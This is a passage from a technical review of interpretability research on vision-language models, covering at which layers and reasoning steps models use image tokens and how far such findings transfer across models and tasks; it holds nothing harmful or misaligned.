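The result could equally mean that the model no longer uses the image tokens by layer 15, so overwriting them there would have no effect, whatever they contained. Copying the early vectors into the middle layers changed the output more, with a divergence of 0.89, which fits this explanation better. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text positions include the one from which the model produces its answer.

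In another test, disabling 20 of the attention heads that attend most to the image lowered the share of captions that another model judged accurate from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. These heads matter for describing a picture, but the test doesn't show that the model uses them late, and it gives little sign that they matter for answering questions.

### Does the task move the layers?

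Within each model, Long and colleagues found the integration point at a similar depth on every benchmark, around layers 18–20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20–22 in Gemma-3-4B. They conclude that the point is a property of the model, not the dataset. But their method isn't precise enough to show that the depth stays the same to within a few layers. When they replaced their judgement with an automatic rule, the point in Gemma-3-4B moved from layer 20 to layer 16. In InternVL3-8B, the rule gave layer 17 on one benchmark and layer 20 on another, while they had chosen layer 16 for both.

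To support their choices, they score each question by the average distance between the vectors with and without the image, from the integration point onwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers on a set of pictures that contradict common knowledge, compared with 0.15 for the same average over earlier layers. But the correlation hardly depends on the exact starting layer. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 0.7970 starting from layer 20 and 0.7973 starting from layer 16, so a good correlation can't show which of the two is the integration point.

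All six benchmarks also call for short answers from a fixed set, and this format may shape the later layers. Palacios and colleagues asked models to classify pictures by choosing from ten lettered options, and changed which letter stood for which class from one question to the next. They measured the share of a last-token vector's nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class. In LLaVA-1.5, this share peaked at about 0.9 at layer 12, then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct option. A question such as "why is this so much?" has no lettered options, so a late stage that assigns letters to classes can't transfer to it in that form.

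Models seem to keep using the image into deeper layers when a task involves reading text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from generated tokens to the image in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. This attention was concentrated in shallow layers and then faded on questions about depth and distance, but it stayed high through the middle and deep layers on text-reading questions.

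They also tested the effect of fine visual detail. They treated each layer's image vectors as a grid and removed the finest variation between neighbouring positions, one quarter of the network at a time. On text and charts, most of the damage came from the two middle quarters. General-knowledge questions were much less sensitive. A researcher who used photographs of dogs to find which layers use the image might therefore miss later layers that matter for reading an electricity bill.

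The choice of task can also affect which layer of the vision encoder works best. Most LLaVA-type models pass the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer to the language model. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested every encoder layer in two models on seven benchmarks, and another layer beat the second-to-last in 13 of the 14 model-benchmark pairs. In one model, the best layer was 27 for most image tasks but 23 for estimating where a person in a video was looking. The gains were at most about three percentage points, and some gain is expected from picking the best of more than 20 layers on the test questions themselves.

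Palacios and colleagues trained only some of the language model's layers on image tasks. In LLaVA-1.5, training layers 6–16 gave 98.9% of the performance of full training, while training the other 21 layers gave 93.7%. The middle layers' advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks where models relied more on the image.

In the OneVision model, though, training only the outer half of the layers still gave 98.0% of full performance, compared with 100.4% for the middle half. This shows that a model can learn to use images with little or no change to its middle layers. Those layers may still be important, because they run even when their weights are fixed. An advantage in training is therefore only indirect evidence of where the model combines image and text.

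### When the image enters by another route

In all the examples so far, the image tokens pass through the language model alongside the words. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared this design, which they call in-context injection, with two forms of layer-wise injection. In one, the text tokens attend to the image features through extra attention blocks between the layers, and a learned gate controls how much the features contribute. In the other, the text tokens attend to the image features through each layer's existing attention. In both, a separate small network prepares the features for each layer, and the features never become tokens that the language model updates.

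The designs used the same training data, vision encoder and language models, so the differences between them are more likely to come from how the image enters the model than they would be in a comparison of published models. However, in-context injection uses more computation than the other designs, because every image token goes through every layer.

With in-context injection, the image vectors changed smoothly from layer to layer and moved close to the text vectors at the end, but with either layer-wise design they changed abruptly between layers and stayed apart from the text vectors. The claim that image tokens "gradually take on meaning" in the middle layers therefore does not apply to the layer-wise models, because each layer receives a newly prepared version of the image.

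The design that uses the existing attention had an attention pattern much like that of in-context injection, yet it performed worse, especially at reading text. Removing fine detail also hurt it much less, which suggests that its image features held less usable detail. So two models can read the image in similar layers and still get different information from it. In the gated design, the gates have the same values for every input, so the model can't increase the image's contribution at a particular layer when a question requires it.

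Findings about text tokens are more likely to hold across the three model designs, because these tokens pass through every layer in all of them. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision uses separate attention blocks to read the image, but Long and colleagues still found an integration point in it, at layer 12 of 40.

PaliGemma shows a smaller difference of this kind. Its image tokens attend to the text as well as to each other, so rewording a question could change them, which it could not do in LLaVA-1.5.

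The language model probably matters too. In Long and colleagues' results, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which both use the language model Vicuna, have integration points at layers 9 and 12 of 32. A later LLaVA model built around Qwen2 has its integration point at layer 15 of 28. That relative depth is much closer to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's than to LLaVA-1.5's, although training data and other features also changed between the LLaVA versions.

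### What two models can have in common

Whether a finding transfers between models depends on the claim being made. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways a mechanism in one language model can correspond to one in another. He developed them for text-only models, but they also apply to how models combine images and text, as the examples in the last column show.

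| Axis | What the two models share | Example for image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Text tokens collect information from the image |
| Positional | The same layer number or relative depth | They do so at layer 9, or 30% of the way through |
| Developmental | The same point in training | The ability appears after a similar amount of training data |
| Relational | The same connections to other components | Collecting visual information comes before settling the answer |
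| Configurational | The same region or geometry in the space of weights or activations | The vectors for dogs and cats have the same arrangement |

Trott regards a match on the functional axis as the minimum requirement for a shared mechanism. Two models may share a mechanism even if they do the same job in different layers, but components with different jobs do not share one just because they are in the same layer. Matches on the other axes add detail and can strengthen the case.

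He tested two of the axes, development and position, on Pythia, a family of text-only models whose developers released versions saved at many points during training. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine copies of each that differed in their random starting weights. In each copy he looked for attention heads that read the immediately preceding token, scoring a head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens by

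$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that always reads the previous token scores 1.

These heads emerged at similar times in all four model sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

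The heads' positions were less consistent. Even among copies of the smallest model that differed only in their random initialization, the strongest head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Across model sizes, the heads tended only somewhat to appear around the middle layers.

The high correlations overstate the agreement somewhat, because any two curves that start near zero, rise and level off will correlate strongly. The similar starting times are better evidence of agreement. The test covers a very simple behaviour in small models, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. But if position varies when only the random start changes, there is little reason to expect an exact layer number to hold across models with different architectures and training data.

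Timing during training may be the most consistent axis in Trott's results, but it is hard to use for multimodal models. Few developers release versions from throughout training, and a multimodal model usually starts from a language model that has already completed most of its training. Long and colleagues examined several stages of LLaVA-1.5's training on image tasks and found that the integration point stayed around layer 12 while the image's effect on later layers grew. This suggests that the integration point was largely set before training on image tasks began, although elsewhere in the paper they place it at layer 9 in the same model.

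### Layer numbers, relative depth and order

Claims about exact layer numbers transfer least well across tasks and models. For LLaVA-1.5 alone, the image begins to matter or matters most at layer 8, 9 or 12, depending on which of the results above is used.

Relative depth predicts the integration point better within a model family than across families. In Gemma 3, the integration point is at layer 20 of 34 in the smallest version tested, 26 of 48 in the next and 35 of 62 in the largest, which is 54% to 59% of the way through. Scaling from the smallest version gives layers 28 and 36 for the other two, which are two layers and one layer too deep. The same rule gives layer 19 for LLaVA-1.5, which is ten layers too deep.

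The order of the stages holds most widely. Palacios and colleagues report both where skipping layers for the image did the most harm and where a linear probe on the last token reached its full accuracy for three models. The harm peaked at an earlier layer than the probe's accuracy in each model, at about layers 8 and 14 respectively in LLaVA-1.5, 12 and 16 in InternVL2-8B, and 16 and 20 in the OneVision model. The logit lens matched the probe only at a later layer in all three. Yu and Lee also found that the stages they defined came in the same order in three models, though at different depths.

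Part of this order is unavoidable, because a model can't settle on an answer that depends on the image before information from the image has arrived. The rest of the order varies more between models. A separate phase of image processing is clear in the OneVision model but not in LLaVA-1.5, and the late review appears in only four of Song and colleagues' seven models.

These comparisons cover models with openly available weights. Long and colleagues note that their method needs access to a model's internal vectors, which excludes commercial models available only through an interface. The same is true of masking, layer skipping and attention knockout. Outside researchers therefore can't use these methods to check whether a closed model follows even the same order of stages, so assuming that it does is an extrapolation. For a new open model, researchers can use the order to decide what to measure,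 and the relative depth of each stage in a closely related model to decide where to start, but they have to find the layer numbers again.

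## Do the findings hold for open-ended answers and long reasoning?

Short-answer studies mostly examine how image information reaches the last token of the prompt. When a model writes a page of reasoning, each new token also passes through every layer, where it can attend to the image tokens, the question and everything written so far. Claims about layers therefore need to specify where in the answer they apply, because a model could read the image in layers 15–20 when writing the tenth token but not when writing the five-hundredth.

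Suppose a model explaining an electricity bill writes early on that the latest reading is an estimate. When generating later tokens, it can get this fact by attending to the image again, to the question tokens (which collected information about the image before the answer began), or, unlike in a one-word answer, to the words it has already written.

The image tokens' vectors don't change as the answer grows, because image tokens can't attend to anything that comes after them. The model computes these vectors once and caches the keys and values that attention needs, so only its use of the image tokens can change as it generates the answer.

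### The image's share of attention

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, studied layers and time together in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters: four from the Qwen3-VL family, three from InternVL-3.5, and Molmo2-8B. The image benchmarks were WeMath (mathematics with figures), LogicVista (visual logic), MMStar (a mix of perception and reasoning) and HallusionBench (illusions and misleading pictures). The prompts asked for a brief account of the model's thinking and then a yes, a no or the chosen option, so only the reasoning was free-form. The reasoning was often short, averaging 109 tokens for Qwen3-VL-4B on HallusionBench.

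For each generated token, they measured how much attention went to the image, the prompt text and the text generated so far. In every model, the image's share peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while the generated text's share kept growing. Throughout the answer, the Qwen3-VL models' attention to the image was strongest in the intermediate layers and weak in the last ones.

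The decline on its own doesn't show that the model is losing interest in the image. Attention weights add up to one, so every new token takes a share from the others. With $N$ image tokens, $T$ prompt tokens and $y$ written tokens, and equal attention scores for all of them, the image's share is

$$a_{\text{img}}(y) = \frac{N}{N + T + y}$$

If attention is spread evenly over all tokens, 576 image tokens alongside a 50-token prompt receive 92% of it at the start and 22% after the model has written 2,000 tokens. The model treats each image token as before, but attention is divided among more tokens.

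Scores aren't equal in practice. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Look on Demand* that the average text token in Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 2.5 times as high as the average image token before the softmax. This ratio doesn't show how much more weight text tokens get, because the softmax depends on differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 2 give the higher-scoring token 20 times the weight of the other, while scores of 0.5 and 0.2, which have the same ratio, give it only 1.35 times the weight. If text tokens do get more weight, dilution is faster. If each text token gets three times the weight of an image token, the image's share in the example falls from 79% to 9%.

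Several studies nevertheless treat the falling share as a sign that models forget the image. *RAVE* (2026) reports the fall across the layers of the language model. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) finds a steeper fall on mathematical problems than on spotting differences between images, but mathematical reasoning also tends to be longer. *Don't Blink* (2026) found that attention to the part of the picture containing the evidence fell by between 57% and 91% from the start of the answer to its end, in three models on three datasets. Under the equal-score formula, the share in the example above would fall by 57% after about 800 written tokens and by 91% after about 6,200, so dilution could explain the smaller falls and perhaps some of the larger ones.

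*Vision Remember* (2025), a study of how to compress image tokens, corrects for the number of tokens by dividing the image's share of attention by its share of the sequence. The result is 1 at every step in the equal-score example, so a drop below 1 would mean that the average image token really was getting less attention than the average token in the sequence.

A rise in the uncorrected share is also informative, because adding text can only lower it. *VisionPulse* (2026) found such rises in Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking when the model was confirming a visual detail, such as a handle, and drops in passages such as "Let's check the options". The early peak that Sammani and Deligiannis found can't come from dilution alone, because dilution would put the highest value at the first token.

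The reasoning text also provides evidence. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and used another model to mark where the text expressed doubt about the reading of the image or about the logic. Doubts about the image became rarer as the reasoning went on, while doubts about the logic peaked in the middle. Dilution doesn't affect this count directly, but a model can write "Let me double-check the image" without attending to the image any differently.

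### Deleting the image partway through an answer

Attention may not reflect what affects an answer, so Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted the image's keys and values from the cache at every layer. They did this after a model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, then let it continue. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over the eight models.

| Image deleted after | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
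|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.9% | 45.6% | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| 50 tokens | 61.2% | 33.4% | 62.2% | 70.7% |
| 100 tokens | 65.3% | 39.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| 200 tokens | 67.2% | 44.0% | 65.2% | 71.5% |
| 300 tokens | 67.6% | 44.9% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

On WeMath and LogicVista, the models still needed the image after the first 50 tokens. Deleting the image at that point cut Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on LogicVista from 51.6% to 27.9%. Deleting it later reduced accuracy much less, and Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the models depend on the image mostly early in the answer.

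The recovery in the table probably overstates this. If an answer ends after 109 tokens, deleting the image at token 200 can't affect it. When a share $p$ of the answers reaches the deletion point, the average loss is $p$ times the loss among those answers. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 4.0 points on LogicVista with the image deleted after 300 tokens. If 40% of its answers were that long, the loss among them would be 10 points. Sammani and Deligiannis report accuracy only for all answers together, so their tables don't give the loss among the longest ones.

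Their headline result is that models can do without up to 59% of the prompt tokens with only a very small loss of accuracy. This matches the result for Qwen3-VL-2B on HallusionBench with deletion after 50 tokens, where accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.8%. They recommend deleting after 200 tokens as the best general compromise and report an average reduction of about 22% at that setting, which matches the average for the four Qwen3-VL models on WeMath and LogicVista. Over all eight models and four benchmarks, the average is lower, at about 12%, because the calculation counts no reduction for answers that end before the deletion or become longer than usual after it.

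They also tested the four Qwen3-VL models on two video benchmarks, MMVU and MVBench, and report that up to 65% of prompt tokens can be deleted without affecting performance. This is true of the 2B model on MMVU, which scored 39.9% normally and 40.0% with deletion after 50 tokens. But the same deletion lowered the 32B model's score on MVBench from 68.0% to 62.5%. They infer that models depend on videos for a shorter time than on images. But the answers about videos were also shorter, so the models may have had less left to write after the deletion.

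### What can stand in for the image

If deleting the image from the cache partway through an answer does no harm, the model didn't need to attend to the image again, but the image's content may still matter. Once the model has written that the reading on the bill is an estimate, it can use that sentence for the rest of the answer. The cache also keeps the vectors for the question and the text written before the deletion. The model computed these vectors while it still had the image, so they may hold visual details that it never put into words.

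*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) came closer to isolating the text's contribution. It gave the model the first part of a normal chain of thought as a prompt, without the image, and let the model finish. If the model processes this prompt afresh, its vectors for the question and the earlier reasoning contain only information from the text. According to *GeoReason* (2026), removing the image halfway through in this way lowered accuracy on a set of hard math problems from 43.1% to 40.9%.

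The first half of the written reasoning therefore seems to have contained nearly all the visual information the model later used. The model may also have been able to solve some problems from the question alone. Removing the image before the first token would show how many, but Sammani and Deligiannis made their earliest deletion after 50 tokens for images and 25 for videos.

*What's in the Image?* shows how much the question tokens can carry. In this early study of open-ended answers, InternVL2-76B described 80 everyday photographs, both normally and under attention knockout. A language model judge then listed the objects in each description and compared the lists. The score, F1, combines the share of objects in the normal description that also appeared in the knockout description with the share of objects in the knockout description that also appeared in the normal one. Because the judge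 was inconsistent about what counted as an object, even nearly identical descriptions scored only about 0.8.

When the tokens the model wrote were blocked from attending to the image at every layer, F1 fell to 0.4. The model still identified the main subject of most pictures, presumably from the question tokens, but missed details. For a photograph of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, it described a pigeon and left out the bagel. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image instead reduced F1 to zero, and the model typically apologised that it couldn't see a picture.

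In another test, the researchers kept only the cached vectors of the request to describe the image and asked yes/no questions about the picture. The model averaged 61%, compared with 85% with the whole image and 50% for guessing. These vectors therefore contain a rough summary of the image that isn't enough to answer most specific questions. The model can describe the main subject from that summary, but it has to attend to the image while writing to include the smaller objects.

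### How deep into the model the image is needed

Sammani and Deligiannis then deleted all image tokens just before a chosen layer, so that this layer and all later ones ran without them, both while the model processed the question and while it wrote the answer. This is the most direct test available of whether the depth found with short answers also applies to long ones. The table gives the Qwen3-VL models' average accuracy on the four image benchmarks, with the relative depth of the deletion in brackets. The layer counts for the smallest and largest models are inferred from the paper's reported memory savings.

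| Model | Image kept throughout | Deleted for last 5 layers | Deleted for last 10 layers | Deleted for last 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 28 layers | 53.7% | 52.8% (82%) | 42.2% (64%) | 38.1% (46%) |
| 4B, 36 layers | 62.5% | 61.8% (86%) | 57.2% (72%) | 47.8% (58%) |
| 8B, 36 layers | 66.3% | 65.4% (86%) | 61.6% (72%) | 51.1% (58%) |
| 32B, 64 layers | 66.0% | 65.1% (92%) | 64.3% (84%) | 49.8% (77%) |

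The models mostly did not need the image in the last five layers. The paper's headline reduction for depth, 11%, comes from this setting and applies only to the smallest model, where five layers are a large share of the total. For the 32B model, the reduction is about 5%.

Deleting the image at earlier layers lowered scores substantially. On short-answer benchmarks, Song and colleagues could mask the image 56–71% of the way through their models with little effect. Here, deleting it at 58% of depth lowered the 4B and 8B models' scores by about 15 points, and deleting it at 64% lowered the 2B model's score by more than 11. Even at 77% of depth, the 32B model lost 16 points. The general pattern still holds, since the middle layers need the image and the last few don't, but the depth at which the image becomes unnecessary doesn't carry over from short-answer benchmarks.

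Longer answers may not explain why the two studies' results differ, because the studies also used different models, questions and ways of removing the image. Deleting the image for the last ten layers lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 5.2 points on HallusionBench, where questions need only a short explanation and a yes or no, and by 4.4 points on WeMath. If answer length were the main cause, we would expect a smaller drop on HallusionBench.

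*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) compares answer lengths better because it tests one-token and longer answers in the same models. The researchers removed all image tokens after a chosen layer. Removing them after an early layer harmed one-token answers fairly little but made captions much worse. Captions came close to normal quality only when the image tokens stayed available into the late layers.

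Part of this difference may arise because longer answers have more tokens that could change. Suppose removing the image at some layer gives each written token a 0.5% chance of changing. A one-token answer would almost always stay the same, but a 200-token caption would change somewhere 63% of the time ($1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$), and one changed word can alter everything after it. The caption would then seem to need deeper layers even if the model processed the image in the same way at every step. The study also used different measures, scoring one-token answers for accuracy and captions for similarity in meaning.

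In *What's in the Image?*, InternVL2-76B didn't show the same need for late layers when describing images. Blocking its access to the image after layer 40 of 80 hardly changed which objects it mentioned. Allowing access only in layers 20–40 gave F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81, about the highest possible given the judge's inconsistency. This halfway cutoff is close to the estimates for short answers, even though these descriptions were whole paragraphs. But the judge counted only objects, so it would have missed a wrong colour or a misread sign.

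The task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the length of the answer. The model needed the image through half of its layers to list objects, but until much later layers to solve mathematical and logical problems. For a question about an electricity bill, the results on figures and logic are probably the better guide, even if the answer is brief.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

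Deleting the image late could also be harmless because the model has already settled on its answer. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a chain of thought off after each token, added "Therefore the answer is", and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In one question about a chart, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was highly confident before the reasoning began, while the 7B version became confident gradually.

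A commitment score summarises each model's curve and is higher when confidence comes earlier. On the models' own chains of thought about charts, the score was 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.77 for the 7B version and 0.24 for InternVL3.5-8B. Larger models generally scored lower. The test tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect early commitment to a wrong one.

If a model's answer is effectively settled at the last token of the prompt, the reasoning that follows would have little influence on it. Findings from short-answer studies, which examine that token, may then also apply to long answers. If confidence builds gradually during the reasoning, studying that token covers only the beginning of the process. How well a short-answer finding transfers can therefore vary between models and between questions put to the same model.

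Written reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.4% on charts when it answered directly and 79.2% when it reasoned first. Jin and colleagues tested 14 models that had no special training for reasoning on 12 kinds of task. Chain of thought lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points on counting objects and 4.6 on locating them, but raised it by 6.1 points on mathematics and 4.9 on questions about several images. On the questions about several images, the models tended to describe each image first and then reason from their descriptions, using text in place of the images.

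Sinha and colleagues also measured how much the answer depended on the image by replacing it with a blank one at each step. On the chart questions, the real image multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 2.6 on average in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 1.06 in the 3B version. They take a small effect to mean weak reliance on the image. But the models were continuing from annotated reasoning, which may already state the relevant chart values. A model that used this text properly would also lose little without the image.

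Their attention results appear to conflict with those of Sammani and Deligiannis. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention to the image was sparse during the reasoning and rose sharply near the final answer, whereas the curves of Sammani and Deligiannis show a gradual decline. But Sammani and Deligiannis aligned all answers at the first token, and the answers ended at different points. Averaging would flatten a peak at the end of each answer, so both patterns could exist in the same model.

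### Every fact right and the answer wrong

To explain a high bill, a model must combine several facts, and finding the layer at which each fact becomes available may not explain how it combines them. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. When there were eight cards, the models had to choose three items that together met every requirement. Only one of the 56 possible sets was valid, so a random guess would succeed 1.8% of the time.

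Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but it chose the valid set for only 19.75% of the grids. Presenting the facts as text raised this to 33.5%, so reading the picture was only part of the difficulty. Dai and colleagues also asked about individual facts with all eight cards in view, to check whether the crowded picture caused the errors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 of the 400 grids, but chose the valid set for only 5.8% of those grids.

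Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the three target cards 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out the set itself, so locating the cards wasn't the main problem either.

Dai and colleagues call this an integration gap, but errors on the individual requirements could account for much of the failure, without a fault in a separate integration step. When they imposed only one kind of requirement, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the category requirements in 95.25% of cases, the numerical limits in 49.5% and the compatibility requirement in 29.75%. Multiplying the three gives 14.0%, close to the 13.25% the model achieved when all of them applied. The calculation is rough, because a single requirement allows more valid sets than all three together.

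Probes at the last token of the prompt could partly identify the correct items. With eight cards, they ranked an item from the solution above one outside it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were much worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

Activation patching gave a clearer indication of the depth at which the model uses information from the prompt. Dai and colleagues made one wrong item look attractive, kept the cases where this misled the model, and replaced the prompt's vectors with those from the unaltered grid. With four cards, this corrected 88% of the errors at layer 24 of the 36-layer Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only 3% at layer 27. They didn't change the vectors of the tokens the model had written, so most of the information passed from the prompt to those tokens had apparently reached them by layer 27. Replacing only the image tokens' vectors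 at layer 24 still corrected many errors.

So a layer two-thirds of the way through the model was still using information at the image positions, even though the answer was only a list. This supports the idea that a demanding task, and not only a long answer, can make later layers use the image. The depth again varied by model. The benefit of patching disappeared around 60% of the way through Gemma-3-4B but lasted to about 85% in InternVL3-8B.

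### When the model looks again

Some systems let a model return to the image while it reasons, most simply by inserting the image again. In the earlier example, a second copy of the 576 image tokens after 2,000 written tokens would raise the image's share of attention from 22% to 36%. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing models the image at regular intervals improved on ordinary reasoning by about 1.5%. The paper describes forgetting the image as the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning, but such a small gain suggests that the models had already extracted most of what they could use.

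Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TVI-CoT*, trained a model to decide when to look at the image as it reasons. When the model writes a special token, an extra attention component selects the image features relevant to the current step and inserts them into the reasoning. The deletion experiments contradict their claim that ordinary models cannot access the image again after first processing it. If that were true, deleting the image after 50 tokens would do no harm. They report a gain of 6.1 points on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, but some of it may come from training the model on about 150,000 new examples of reasoning.

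Other models crop or enlarge part of the picture, an approach that OpenAI's o3 popularised. A crop in the transcript doesn't prove that the model used it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) separates the effects of the returned crop, the original image and the decision to crop. In many runs, the crop did not carry the information that determined the answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites similar results, in which most of the improvement from training models to use such tools came from the models' own abilities rather than the returned images.

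Cropping also changes what a layer-wise study has to measure. A crop's tokens come after the question and some of the reasoning, so rewording the question can change them, unlike the original image's tokens, which come before the question in models such as LLaVA-1.5. A probe at the last prompt token runs before the crop exists.

In Zhang and colleagues' *Look on Demand*, a text-only language model does the reasoning. It never receives image tokens, but sends questions to a separate multimodal model and gets written answers back. The system scored 45.7% on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step visual reasoning, when the language model wrote each question based on the previous answers, compared with 40.1% when it wrote them all in advance. Because the multimodal model answers one specific question at a time, its task is much closer to a short-answer experiment than to writing a page of reasoning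 about a bill.

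## What evidence would show that a finding transfers?

The statement "layers 5–11 combine the image with the words" is hard to test because it doesn't specify a model, a range of inputs or a measurement. Statements like this caused some of the apparent contradictions about the early layers of LLaVA-1.5. A testable version, with invented numbers, is that blocking LLaVA-1.5's question tokens from attending to the image tokens at layers 8–14 lowers accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on questions about printed text in photographed documents. The claim would apply to any wording of those questions.

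Researchers could show that this claim is wrong and identify which part is wrong. If the effect appears for receipts but not for electricity bills, the claim covers too wide a range of images. If it appears at layers 12–18, the claim is wrong about which layers do the job but may be right about what the job is.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what causal inference can offer interpretability, provides a checklist for writing interpretability claims. Researchers using it state the exact quantity they measured, the explanations they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied and the inputs to which the claim applies. In one example, a finding about subject–verb agreement covers English sentences in GPT-2 small, but not other languages, larger models or other tasks.

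A claim also has to specify what should stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a circuit or a layer, as a hypothesis. It cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. Likewise, the order of the stages carried over between multimodal models better than the layer numbers did.

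### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder to sort claims by the kind of evidence they need. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. The table illustrates the rungs with a model that reads electricity bills.

| Rung | Layer-wise example | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
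| Association | A probe at layer 12 predicts whether the reading on a bill is an estimate | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Blocking attention to the image at layers 8–14 lowers average accuracy on 1,000 questions about bills | Whether other layers could do the same job, and whether the effect holds for other inputs |
| Counterfactual | The model misread one particular bill, and would have read it correctly with a different vector at layer 12 | Whether the same change would correct other mistakes |

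In symbols, let $h$ be the vector at a layer, $y$ the answer and $x_0$ one particular input. The three rungs concern

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y), \qquad p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y), \qquad y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The first expression means that knowing the vector helps predict the answer. In the second, $do$ means that the researcher sets the vector to $\tilde h$ instead of observing its value. The third compares the model's answer to $x_0$ with the answer it would have given to the same input if the vector had been $\tilde h$.

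An association can arise without a causal link. Suppose one supplier estimates nearly all its readings and prints a large logo on its bills. A probe could then predict "estimated" from the logo, while the model's answer depends on the small print, which is encoded in other directions in the same vector. Changing the direction the probe uses and checking whether the model's answer changes would help reveal this.

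According to Joshi and colleagues, if patching a group of components changes the answer, this shows that the patch is sufficient to affect the output. It doesn't show that the model needs those components, or that no others could do the same job. They endorse an earlier recommendation to test in both directions, by restoring normal vectors in a corrupted run and by corrupting the same vectors in a normal run. Both tests are useful because a model may not need the components it normally uses. The models that Salazar and colleagues studied normally recognised objects by the direct route, but could still recognise them without it.

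Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about single inputs when they describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can run a model twice on the same bill, with the same random seed, and change one vector in the second run, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues accept in their worked example that such a test can support a claim about that one run. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, for instance whether later layers may adjust to the new vector, and to draw conclusions about other inputs.

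The rungs therefore don't measure how well a finding transfers. The average effect of a knockout on a thousand bills is better evidence about other bills than a precise counterfactual about one. A researcher needs evidence from both the right rung and the right range of inputs.

### How often do claims exceed their evidence?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how well researchers match their wording to their methods. They assigned each claim two rungs on the causal ladder, one for its method and one for its wording. For example, activation patching counts as intervention, but calling the result "the circuit" counts as a counterfactual claim because it implies that there is no other circuit.

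Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was two rungs for 23 of them, typically because a paper reported a probe's success by saying that the model "encodes" something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the stronger wording.

The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Language models did all the annotation, with some human oversight. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figure in an interactive session, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims with a fixed prompt. Their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5 itself gave only 42% this time. The models' agreement on which rung the wording belonged to was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was below the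 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues checked claims against the original papers for only 12 of the 50 papers.

The coding rules also raise the rate. They count "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they treat "the circuit" the same even if the paper adds that other circuits may exist. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47%. The rules for annotators place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist for researchers places it on the association rung. Using the checklist's placement would remove some of the two-rung gaps.

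Joshi and colleagues say that the rate is not evidence that the findings are unreliable. The rate also doesn't count failures to transfer, because the score compares only the rungs. A paper could test a knockout on one template, describe it in causal language, apply the result to every question a user might ask, and still have a gap of zero. The pilot mainly gives readers a reason to check which method supports a sentence before relying on its verb.

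### Present, used and given a role

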